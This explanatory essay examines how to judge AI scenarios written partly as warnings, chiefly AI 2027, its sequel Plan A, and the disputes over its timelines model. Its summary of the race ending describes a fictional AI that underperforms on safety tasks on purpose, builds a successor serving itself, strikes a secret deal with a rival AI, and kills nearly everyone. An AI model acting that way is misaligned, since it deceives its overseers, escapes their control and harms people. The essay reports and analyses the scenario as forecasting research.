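# How to judge AI scenarios that are written partly to prevent the future they describe

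## What these scenarios are and why counting hits and misses is not enough

An AI scenario is a step-by-step account of how artificial intelligence might develop, usually with dates. Writing one forces an author to check whether separate expectations fit together, and it gives critics something specific to disagree with. Some authors also write scenarios as warnings, describing a catastrophe in the hope that governments, companies and voters will avoid it. These warning scenarios are awkward to judge afterwards because their authors don't want them to come true.

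Twentieth-century warnings that population growth would end in mass starvation are an older example of the problem. According to an encyclopedia entry at the economics site Econlib, the warnings helped to spur advances in farming that have since made the famine unlikely. A critic can count the warnings as a failed prediction, while a defender can say they worked. The absence of famine can't settle the argument, because it fits both views. It also fits a third possibility, that plant breeders would have raised yields at about the same time without the warnings.

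### AI 2027

Detailed stories about AI raise the same difficulty. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published online on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Eli Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen came from AI policy and safety research, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard computer science student. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the team's material as a story.

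In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo posted an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. It correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. But Alexander (2025) points out in *Introducing AI 2027* that the rise in AI-generated propaganda Kokotajlo expected never came, and that the chip controls and the first AI victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy came well before he predicted. AI 2027 found a much larger audience. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, put its readership in the millions, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. Readership matters because a scenario can change the outcome it predicts only if people read it.

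The story runs in dated chapters, a few for 2025 and 2026 and then one for each month of 2027. It follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that stands in for whichever real company is ahead and leads its competitors by three to nine months. The leading Chinese company, also invented, is DeepCent. OpenBrain's strategy is to build AI that is good at AI research, use it to build better AI, and repeat.

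Kokotajlo and colleagues give numbers for this loop. In early 2026 OpenBrain's models speed up its progress on algorithms by 50%, so the company makes a week and a half of progress each week. By January 2027 it progresses three times as fast as it would without AI. In March it runs 200,000 copies of an AI that programs better than the best humans. By September a system called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and algorithms improve about fifty times faster than they would without AI. By then Chinese spies have stolen an earlier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and the US and Chinese governments treat AI as an arms race.

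Then OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. When they add random noise to the model, it gets better at some safety tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo in October 2027, and a joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model.

The story splits here into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. The successor wins the American government's trust and eventually makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart that neither country knows about. In mid-2030, the AI that results from this deal kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, two members vote differently, and the result is 6–4 against continuing. Researchers shut Agent-4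 down and build systems whose reasoning people can follow, and the United States ends up with superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at practically every mental task) that does what its owners want. But those owners are a small committee of executives and officials, and Alexander concedes in his own summary that "technofeudalism" would be a fair word for the result.

The authors wrote one period at a time, asking at each point what would happen next, and then scrapped the draft and started again. They wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same premises. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the main actors and decide what each would do, move by move. They also collected comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technical side. That is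 a lot of preparation for a piece of this kind, but people can comment on a draft without believing it. And while a game may show how officials would react to an AI that speeds up research fiftyfold, it can't show whether such an AI will exist by September 2027.

*AI 2027* is both a forecast and a warning. Kokotajlo and colleagues write, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and say that neither ending is a recommendation. They also hope to start a conversation about how to steer toward better futures, and they say that slowing down is the better of the two choices.

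AI 2027 was less confident as a forecast than its title suggests. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AI this powerful, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile, which would leave roughly a four-in-five chance that things go more slowly. The authors consider the chapters up to the end of 2026, which mostly extend existing trends in computing power and test scores, much better grounded than the rest. They think the leap in 2027 could plausibly go about five times slower or faster.

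### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. Its authors are four of the five from the earlier scenario, plus Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead. Alexander wrote some of the text but is not listed as an author, partly so that he could discuss it more freely. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the United States proposes a joint regime to China in the late 2020s, under which each country inspects the other's data centres. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. Both countries then raise the permitted level of AI in step, pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make stronger AI safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing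 Plan A* that the scenario assumes America makes only good choices, while other countries have to behave believably.

The authors told Rodriguez and Cox that something like Plan A has a 5–20% chance of happening. If there is no deal by 2040, events will have gone as they expected, so the "miss" will be almost useless for judging their advice. But the advice also contains forecasts that could be wrong, such as that superintelligence would come around 2030 without a deal, or that China would accept one.

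### Forecasts, scenarios and prophecies

Arguments about these documents often go wrong because people use one word for several kinds of statement. A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, preferably with a date and a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A *scenario* combines many events into one sequence, which its author may or may not think likely. For example, a couple planning an outdoor wedding might talk through an afternoon when it rains, the marquee leaks and the band goes home. A *conditional forecast* applies only if a stated condition holds, as in "if you leave after eight, you will miss the train." Leaving at half past seven and catching the train does not refute that forecast.

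Predictions about people can also change the outcomes they predict. A *self-defeating prophecy* becomes false, or less likely, because people hear it and act on it. For example, the radio warns of a jam on the ring road, so drivers stay away and the road is clear. A *self-fulfilling prophecy* becomes true, or more likely, for the same reason. For example, a student who feels sure of failing an exam worries instead of studying, and fails. A *reflexive prediction* is any prediction whose publication changes its odds in either direction.

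The student example comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced both ideas to social science. He described the self-defeating kind in a 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of deliberate action. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he coined the name for its opposite and illustrated it with an imaginary bank. The bank is sound, but a rumour of insolvency spreads, and depositors withdraw so much money that it becomes insolvent. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof of having been right. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict. He also mentioned two nations that believe war between them is inevitable and arm against each other until it comes, an example that may be relevant to stories about an AI arms race.

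Counting hits and misses can mislead because people may act on a prediction and so change the outcome. A prediction that a bank will fail may come true because depositors hear it and withdraw their money, while a forecast of heavy traffic on a ring road may turn out wrong because drivers avoid the road.

Warnings of catastrophe are especially likely to make themselves false, because hardly anyone wants the catastrophe and some of the people who hear the warning can help prevent it. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* proposes conditional forecasts as the remedy. For example, a climate scientist can estimate how bad warming will get if nobody responds and how bad it will get with a strong response, and both estimates can be correct.

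A reader of the essay replied that a prediction can influence its target and still be accurate. Suppose a town spends more on its dike when forecasters announce a higher flood risk, so that the true risk is 60% minus half the announced figure. If they announce 60%, the true risk falls to 30% and they are wrong, but if they announce 40%, the true risk is 40% and they are right. A forecaster who cared only about keeping the town dry would announce 100%, which would lower the risk to 10%. That forecast would be badly wrong, and the town would probably trust the next one less. Accuracy and prevention require different announcements here, which is a good reason to ask which one an author was aiming for.

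Conditional forecasts help but do not fully solve the problem, because only one of the conditions will occur. If governments respond, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had not.

### Scoring AI 2027 by counting

Some claims in *AI 2027* can be judged by counting hits and misses. For instance, Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that AI agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. Few readers had any reason to prevent that, so the prediction can simply be scored as a hit or a miss.

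Counting hits and misses becomes less useful later in the story. The two endings exclude each other, so at least one must be a miss. The dates will probably be too early even if the authors' underlying model is right, because their own median forecasts were later. The most important claims are also the ones readers might act on. If a real AI company prevents a theft of its model weights because its managers read about the theft from OpenBrain and improved security, the scenario gets another miss.

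Excusing every miss in this way would be just as much of a mistake, because no evidence could then count against the author. The philosopher Hans Jonas defended alarmists against ridicule when the disaster they feared did not come, but that defence has to be justified in each case. It holds only if someone heard the warning, acted differently because of it, and did enough to affect the outcome.

Judging such a scenario fairly takes eight checks. A reader can make four of them on the day it appears, with little more than the text:

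1. Sort its claims into forecasts, warnings and recommendations.
2. Test its confidence, and in particular whether vivid detail has made the story seem likelier than it is.
3. Test its way out: would the escape it describes actually work?
4. Test its use for decisions, by asking who would choose differently after reading it, and whether they would choose better.

Four more have to wait for events:

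5. Grade the predictions that have come due, as reviewers have begun to do for *AI 2027*.
6. Work out what each hit or miss proves, given that people had read the prediction.
7. Reconstruct what would have happened without the warning or the response to it.
8. Trace what the text caused, including any harm.

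## Sorting the claims: forecast, warning or recommendation

A reader has to work out what a scenario claims before judging it. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their goal in *AI 2027* was "predictive accuracy". In footnote 4 to that sentence, they explain that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. They deny doing this and add, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!"

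### What the group was trying to do

The goal and the footnote are compatible because the goal concerns what the authors believed and the footnote what they wanted. A doctor who tells a smoker to expect a heart attack before sixty is trying to be accurate but would be glad to be wrong. But *AI 2027* is a story in the present tense, and few of its sentences are conditional forecasts, so readers have to supply the condition.

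Critics have read the text as advocacy anyway. Reboot's *the future is constructed not predicted*, a discussion in a technology publication, asks why the authors make the story look inevitable when they hope it won't happen, why they mention that hope only in a footnote, and why they don't point out where people could still change course. The complaint has some force. AI Futures Project's launch announcement, *Our first project*, gives the group's mission as helping to "make AGI go well". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means roughly AI that beats top human experts at nearly every mental task.) According to the group's *About Us*, Thomas Larsen previously founded an advocacy organisation for AI safety, and Daniel Kokotajlo oversees policy recommendations as well as research. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland said that a scenario feels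 "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and reaches a wider audience. Those are reasons to choose the format for communication, though he gave forecasting reasons too.

But the group also invited people to prove it wrong. It offered $100 for any error and at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast, and it offered to bet against people who disagreed. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that concrete predictions make it possible "to evaluate years later who was right". People who only wanted to raise an alarm would have had little reason to do this.

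The authors wanted both to be accurate and to influence events, and arguing over which aim came first probably won't help much. A figure for a company's revenue is right or wrong whatever the motive behind it. But the motive is a reason to look harder at how confidently the claims are stated, and to sort them one by one instead of giving the whole document one label.

The two endings of *AI 2027* need different labels. *AI 2027* presents the race ending as the most plausible outcome, so that ending is a forecast as well as a warning. The slowdown ending is its best guess at what would keep humans in control from the same starting point, which makes it a conditional forecast, and a fairly hopeful one. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a sympathetic response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about superintelligence, calls the slowdown ending "an exercise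 in hope" and finds only the race ending realistic. *AI 2027* also endorses some of the choices in the story, such as the vote to slow down, and those can be read as recommendations.

Some details are not really forecasts. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the big questions, such as timing, misalignment (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) and government involvement. It then filled in specifics it knew were individually unlikely. For the goals of the fictional AI systems, he recalled giving the chosen answer perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

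He also explained why a story shouldn't just list the most likely event for each month. Suppose a shock has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. It probably won't happen in any particular month, so such a story would leave it out. Yet the chance of at least one such shock over 24 months is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A shock in the story may therefore stand in for a whole class of shocks, and a grader should decide early whether to look for that exact event or for any event of the same kind.

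### Three groups of claims

Once the filler is out of the way, each remaining claim goes into one of three groups according to what readers could do about it before its date:

- *Fixed* claims are those that readers can hardly affect in time, such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power.
- *Movable* claims are those that some readers could partly affect, such as how well a company guards its models or how far a government gets involved.
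- *Feared* claims describe the outcome that the warning is meant to avert, or the decision that leads to it.

Sorting a claim requires knowing who would have to act differently to change the outcome, whether those people are likely to have heard the prediction, and whether they had the time and means to act. The date matters as much as the topic. When *AI 2027* appeared, companies had already ordered many of the chips and buildings that would determine computing power in 2026, so hardly any reader could change that figure. People could still change a figure for 2035, because a treaty or a law could come first.

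Only fixed claims can be graded like a weather forecast. When a movable claim turns out wrong, someone has to check whether the prediction changed anyone's behaviour. When a feared outcome doesn't happen, as with the famine warnings, that alone doesn't show whether the warning was mistaken or helped prevent the outcome.

The table sorts ten claims from *AI 2027*. The last column gives a condition that the sentence itself leaves out.

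| Claim | Date due | Group | Unstated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mid-2025 agents will score 85% on SWEBench-Verified", a test of repairing real software | Mid-2025 | Fixed | Companies keep publishing comparable scores |
| OpenBrain makes "algorithmic progress 50% faster than they would without AI assistants" | Early 2026 | Fixed | The company uses its best models on its own research |
| China's leader "sets in motion the nationalization of Chinese AI research" | Mid-2026 | Movable | No agreement with the United States makes the race less urgent |
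| OpenBrain earns $35 billion in a year | End of 2026 | Fixed | No government stops it selling its leading models |
| AI worldwide draws 38 gigawatts at peak | End of 2026 | Fixed | No war or embargo cuts off chips from Taiwan |
| "there is a 10,000 person anti-AI protest in DC" | Late 2026 | Movable | Organisers don't act because of the story itself |
| China's leadership "tells their spies and cyberforce to steal the weights" | February 2027 | Movable | Security at the company stays too weak to stop a state |
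| "Agent-3 is a fast and cheap superhuman coder" | March 2027 | Fixed, but close to movable | No law, treaty or company decision slows the research |
| "The committee votes 6–4 to continue internal use of Agent-4" | October 2027 | Feared | A Chinese rival is only two months behind |
| "the AI releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities" | Mid-2030 | Feared | The committee voted to continue and no later safeguard worked |

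The claim about the superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer while being faster and cheaper, is the hardest to classify. A government could in principle have delayed this milestone within two years of publication. But AI Futures Project considered major government intervention unlikely before a company had automated its research engineering, and few individual readers could affect the date. That seems a good enough reason to call the claim fixed, as long as the condition that no government intervenes in a major way is on record. The group's tabletop exercise begins in the story's April 2027, right after this milestone, because that is the last period that feels to the group "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, it expects governments to consider extreme moves.

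Publishing the protest forecast could also help it come true. Ten thousand people is a small enough crowd that activists who had read *AI 2027* could assemble it. When publication can influence the outcome, there is reason for caution in judging forecasts that come true as well as those that fail.

The last row has a further problem, because Lifland told AXRP that he put the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans below 50%, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. So even a reader who accepts every earlier step should give the killing about a 50% chance. The 2030 date should be treated as even less certain, since he said the group had not thought much about the exact timing.

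### The year in the title

The date in the title of *AI 2027* was a weaker claim than many readers thought. They naturally took it to be the year when the scenario was expected to happen.

A forecaster who is unsure of a date spreads probability over many years, and several different years can then summarise the same forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 9% in 2030 and 40% later. The most likely year, called the mode, is 2027. The median is the date by which the running total reaches 50%. The total is 40% at the end of 2028 and 51% at the end of 2029, so the median falls in late 2029. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 74% chance that AGI comes later.

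The mode tends to fall before the median because delays can be very long, while nothing can arrive before today. Lifland told AXRP he gave full automation of coding about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, with a median around 2032 and a 75th percentile near 2040. The long tail also makes it risky to estimate the time between two events by subtracting their medians. His medians for automated coding and for AGI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years.

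For example, suppose one step follows another, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, but both take one year only 36% of the time, so the median for finishing both is 11 years. A reader who subtracted the first step's median from the median for both would wrongly conclude that the second step usually takes ten years.

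The 2027 date started out as a median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2027 when the group began its first draft in January 2024. His median moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, and Lifland's was 2031 by then. Scott Alexander admitted in *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland also told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

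Careful readers could find out on the day *AI 2027* was published that 2027 was its modal year and not its median, but the text didn't make this easy. One box describes the speed of progress during 2027 as "roughly our median guess". That phrase refers to how long AI takes to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outclassing everyone, not to when this begins. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the introduction saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

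The note didn't prevent the confusion. When AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model around the turn of the year, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date. The group objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared his old most likely year with a different kind of figure from the new model. Some of these reports also mistook Lifland's later estimates for Kokotajlo's.

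The size of the slip depends a good deal on which statistic is used. Comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with Kokotajlo's January 2026 median of December 2030 suggests a shift of about three and a half years. Comparing the two medians, with "2028" counted as the middle of that year, gives about two and a half. Lifland told AXRP that the most likely year in these forecasts was 2028 or 2029, so comparing most likely years gives a shift of one or two years. Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

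The forecast moved later on all of these measures, so the correction doesn't justify the original date. It does change what a miss in 2027 would mean, because the forecast never gave that year even odds.

The group said it was partly to blame because it hadn't reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. It wrote to each publication's contact address. According to a reply under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one publication answered and denied that its article contained any error.

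### How sorting goes wrong

The most tempting mistake is to choose a claim's label after seeing the result. Suppose a scenario makes ten claims about outcomes it could influence, and five come true. A defender can call the hits good forecasts and the misses successful warnings, and report a score of five out of five. A hostile critic can call the hits self-fulfilling and the misses plain errors, and report zero out of five. Both scores come from the same results, so neither is evidence of the forecaster's skill.

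In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, a friendly reader of *AI 2027*, credits it with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026 and "something like the fight over Fable", an Anthropic model. The prediction about coding agents is close to a fixed claim, so he is entitled to count it. The prediction of a fight over a model is movable, because officials and companies decide whether to have one. It can count as a hit as long as the story's other claims about governments count as misses when they fail.

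Unstated conditions are a less obvious problem. "No treaty" is a reasonable condition for a forecast of superintelligence in December 2027, but if nobody wrote it down, a defender can claim afterwards that the forecast also depended on some other condition that failed, say because of a chip shortage, a nervous company board or a change in political opinion in Washington. Events like these happen in almost any year, so almost any failed forecast could be excused this way.

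The group has since become more explicit. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which puts real progress at 70–90% of the story's pace, gives its forecasts as "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". Stating the condition is better than leaving it implied, but it probably won't be met, because companies always hold something back for reasons of cost, safety or law. To keep such a forecast testable, someone has to say how large a delay would mean it no longer applies, and what public evidence would show that delay.

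The remedy is to assign each claim to a group, in writing, before its date arrives. Each entry needs the claim's original wording, its date, its group, its condition and the evidence that would settle it. The entry for the theft in the table might record the claim that Chinese intelligence steals the weights of a leading American model by the end of February 2027. It would list the claim as movable, with the condition that it lapses if the company has by then reached the security level that the research organisation RAND describes as adequate against nation states. A public statement by the company or the US government would count as evidence. Silence would leave the claim open, since victims don't always announce a theft.

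It also helps to treat a claim as fixed unless you can name the people who might change the outcome and explain how they would do it in the time available. Without that default, graders could put any claim in the movable group, where misses are easier to forgive. If two graders still disagree about a claim, they can score it both ways and report both results.

In December 2026 it is too late to sort the claims about 2025, and most of those about 2026, without hindsight. Anyone who sorts them now should say that they already know how many of those claims turned out. The chapters set in 2027 begin in January, so there are still a few weeks to write down what would count as a hit, a miss or a broken condition for the theft, the superhuman coder and the committee's vote.

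## Checking whether detail and vividness have inflated confidence

Once a reader knows what a scenario's authors are claiming, the next step is to check whether anyone, including the authors, believes the claims more firmly than the evidence allows. Stories make this difficult because adding a detail often makes a story feel more likely, even though the whole story becomes less likely to come true when one more thing has to happen.

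### What psychologists found

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy and collected their experiments on it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In the best known, they described Linda, an imaginary 31-year-old who is single, outspoken and bright, and who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then asked 142 students which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it.

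Critics such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer have objected that people may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and some students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". The second objection can't explain an experiment much closer to scenario writing. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the break plus the invasion. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody was comparing the two.

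An invasion of Poland supplies a reason for the break, and people seem to judge a forecast partly by whether they can see how it would come about. The experiment doesn't show which estimate was wrong, though. Perhaps the first group put the chance of a break too low because no route to it came to mind. A scenario can help readers by showing them a route they had missed, which gives them a reason to think the outcome more likely. Details such as the date and vote count of a fictional committee meeting don't give them such a reason.

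Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated the victory it had imagined as more likely than the other group did. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) found that imagining can affect behaviour. They gave some homeowners in Arizona information about cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying it. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 47% of the second.

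People can also underrate a danger because it is hard to imagine. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease. Some read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others read about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who tried to imagine having the easily pictured symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who struggled to imagine the vague ones thought they were less likely to. So a reader may overrate the danger in a well-told story and underrate one that nobody has managed to dramatise.

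Writers spend longer with a scenario's details than their readers do. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, 2025) recommends testing policies by writing scenarios about them, but warns that an author who has described a future in painstaking detail may overestimate its chances. It also acknowledges that writing can make authors more confident while they are still confused about parts they glossed over.

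Asking for counts instead of percentages helps a little. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure, even though it is part of the first. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. Readers of a scenario can likewise ask in how many of 100 futures starting from today each event would happen. Preferably, they would write down an estimate for the outcome alone before reading the story.

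### Ten steps at 80%

The standard objection to long scenarios is that a reader may find every step convincing and still not be justified in believing the whole story, because the probabilities multiply. If a story needs ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% each, it is about 35%.

Defenders have three good answers. The first is that the steps are seldom independent. Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely. In one, AI research is easy to automate and each step has a 98% chance. In the other, each step has a 62% chance. A reader who doesn't know which world this is should still give each step 80%, but the chance of all ten rises to about 41%, the average of 0.98¹⁰ and 0.62¹⁰.

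Multiplying is still valid as long as each figure is the chance of a step *given that the earlier ones have happened*. In this example that chance climbs from 80% for the first step to about 97% for the tenth, because each success makes the easy world more probable. So a critic who multiplies has to ask for conditional chances, and a defender who has supplied them can't appeal to correlation again, because those chances already account for it.

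AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group's rebuilt forecasting model, gives figures for how the timing and speed of AI takeoff are related. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, and it is fast when each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last. On one measure of this acceleration, 17% of all simulations were at least as aggressive as the median case in the group's older model, compared with 35% of simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. If such a coder had a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, the chance of both that arrival and an acceleration at least this aggressive would be 3.4% if the two were independent, but 7% with the model's correlation. Kokotajlo doubts that the correlation is right, since a later takeoff would have far more computing power behind it.

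The other two answers are about which version of the story the critic is multiplying probabilities for. Many details don't matter to the argument, and many similar futures can be likely together even when no single one is. Suppose a story has three essential steps, each with an 80% chance, and seven incidental details that could each have gone three equally likely ways. The three steps together have a 51% chance. The story exactly as written has about one chance in 4,300, but that number matters little.

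An author can abuse this defence by defining the family of similar futures after the fact and stretching it to include whatever happened. The family's probability also doesn't apply to the specific details. A reader who gives the three steps a 51% probability has no reason to give the same probability to a 6–4 vote in October 2027.

### Finding the steps that matter

A scenario doesn't mark which parts are holding it up. The group points out in *Scenario Scrutiny* that a story follows a single path, and that writing "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" would be awkward. Readers have to do the marking themselves, by reversing each detail in turn and asking whether the ending still follows. In *AI 2027*, the name of the company, the protest in Washington and the exact vote can all go. By this test the race ending needs roughly five things:

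1. AI takes over the coding, and then the rest, of AI research.
2. This speeds up research enormously, although the number of chips is limited.
3. The resulting AI has goals its makers didn't intend, and they fail to correct them.
4. The people in charge keep using it anyway.
5. It becomes able to kill nearly everyone, and does.

Suppose a reader gives these steps probabilities of 60%, 60%, 50%, 60% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. The product is about 5%, so by these estimates the whole story is improbable. That doesn't refute the warning, because a 5% chance that nearly everyone dies would still be alarming, and other routes could lead to the same outcome.

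The steps most worth examining are those where informed people's estimates differ most. In Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027*, a writer who also expects fast progress in coding singles out the second step. In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder makes research five times as fast. The reviewer estimates between 20% faster and three times as fast, because AI companies already have more ideas than they have chips to test them on. Research that would take 50 months without AI would take ten at the speed in *AI 2027*, and between 17 and 42 at the reviewer's.

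The review also questions the story's assumption that more than 80% of the leading company's computing power goes to research in 2027, which requires investors to expect huge revenue. It notes how much uncertainty the story leaves out, since Lifland's 80% range for the time needed to make the coder cheap and fast enough ran from one month to four years.

### The dispute over the timelines model

Critics also strongly disputed the forecast date of the superhuman coder. The most thorough criticism was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. The group's forecast rested partly on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate, here 80%. The simpler version of the group's model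 started with a time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, with the first doubling taking four and a half months. The group put about 45% of the weight on a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total is 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. According to titotal, a Reddit user changed the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035. The date depends heavily on the 10%, though. At 8% the curve takes 56 months to reach infinity, and at 15% only 30. The original model included no uncertainty in the 10%.

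*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve must bend upward at some point. It also argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the first doubling as well, which moves the whole curve to the right. Both arguments are reasonable answers to the charge that an accelerating curve is absurd. But they don't justify the particular curve, and the forecasters had earlier called their choice of function "fairly arbitrary".

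titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the 11 measurements almost equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months, and the data couldn't show which was right. Six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, predicted superhuman coding anywhere from less than a year away to ten years away, or never. The authors agreed, and said the passage would have fit on their own blog.

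They also conceded a plain mistake. The model assumed that AI was already making research about 1.1 times as fast and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, and it interpolated between the two. When titotal ran the calculation backwards to 2022, the multiplier fell to about 0.6, which would mean AI had slowed research down. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, but the code interpolated all of it. Halfway to the superhuman coder, it therefore gave a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Correcting this moved the median nine months later.

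The more embarrassing error concerned a graph. *AI 2027* showed a rising curve of time horizons to explain its early-2027 date, and Kokotajlo and Alexander later posted versions with new test results added, as modest support for the forecast. But the model hadn't produced the curve. Lifland had drawn it separately to give a rough sense of the path, and an early version left out the two oldest measurements, which made the fit look better. Months after the critique, the group also found a mistake in the curve's code. Each doubling of the time horizon was supposed to get 15% easier, but the code had applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm.

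The AI Futures Project has a point when it objects that the mistake understated its case, because the published curve rose faster in 2025 than the model did. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures actual progress in time horizons at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. Still, the direction of the error was luck, and anyone who checked new results against the graph was not testing the forecast.

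Some of titotal's criticisms held up less well. The second version of the model included a curve fitted to a research engineering benchmark, but titotal showed that the simulations used the forecasters' own guesses instead. The write-up was unclear about this, but it did list the guesses in a table, and titotal withdrew the word "falsehood". The broader complaint, that people shouldn't base life decisions on such models, is harder to defend. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response by someone who accepted the point about the graph, said titotal was much more confident in the philosophical conclusions than in the technical ones.

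In June 2025 Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the critique wouldn't significantly change their median, then edited the reply to say that it might. After they addressed all the errors found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few they found themselves, the median in the simpler version moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. This was a large correction to the date in the scenario's title, though 2027 remained a serious possibility.

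The model the group rebuilt in December 2025 went further. With its main settings at their median values, it put the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old model did. Better modelling accounted for more of this change than new evidence did. Roughly two of the five years came from expecting less help from AI before that point, partly because the old model had ignored how research gets harder as easy discoveries run out. Another year came from counting the chips needed for experiments, which the Inference reviewer had criticised the old model for leaving out. The rest came from revised parameter estimates and slower projected growth in chips and staff.

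Then the rebuilt model erred in the other direction. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, drew on a METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone was speeding progress up 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. This had under a 4% chance in even their most aggressive simulations, which were less than three months old. All of the authors now expect an AI that outperforms the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

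The old date looks much better than it did a year ago, but the criticisms of the old model are still correct. A faulty calculation can produce a nearly right answer, particularly when its authors chose many of the inputs by intuition. The episode supports a wide range of dates, and titotal and the model's authors largely agreed on that.

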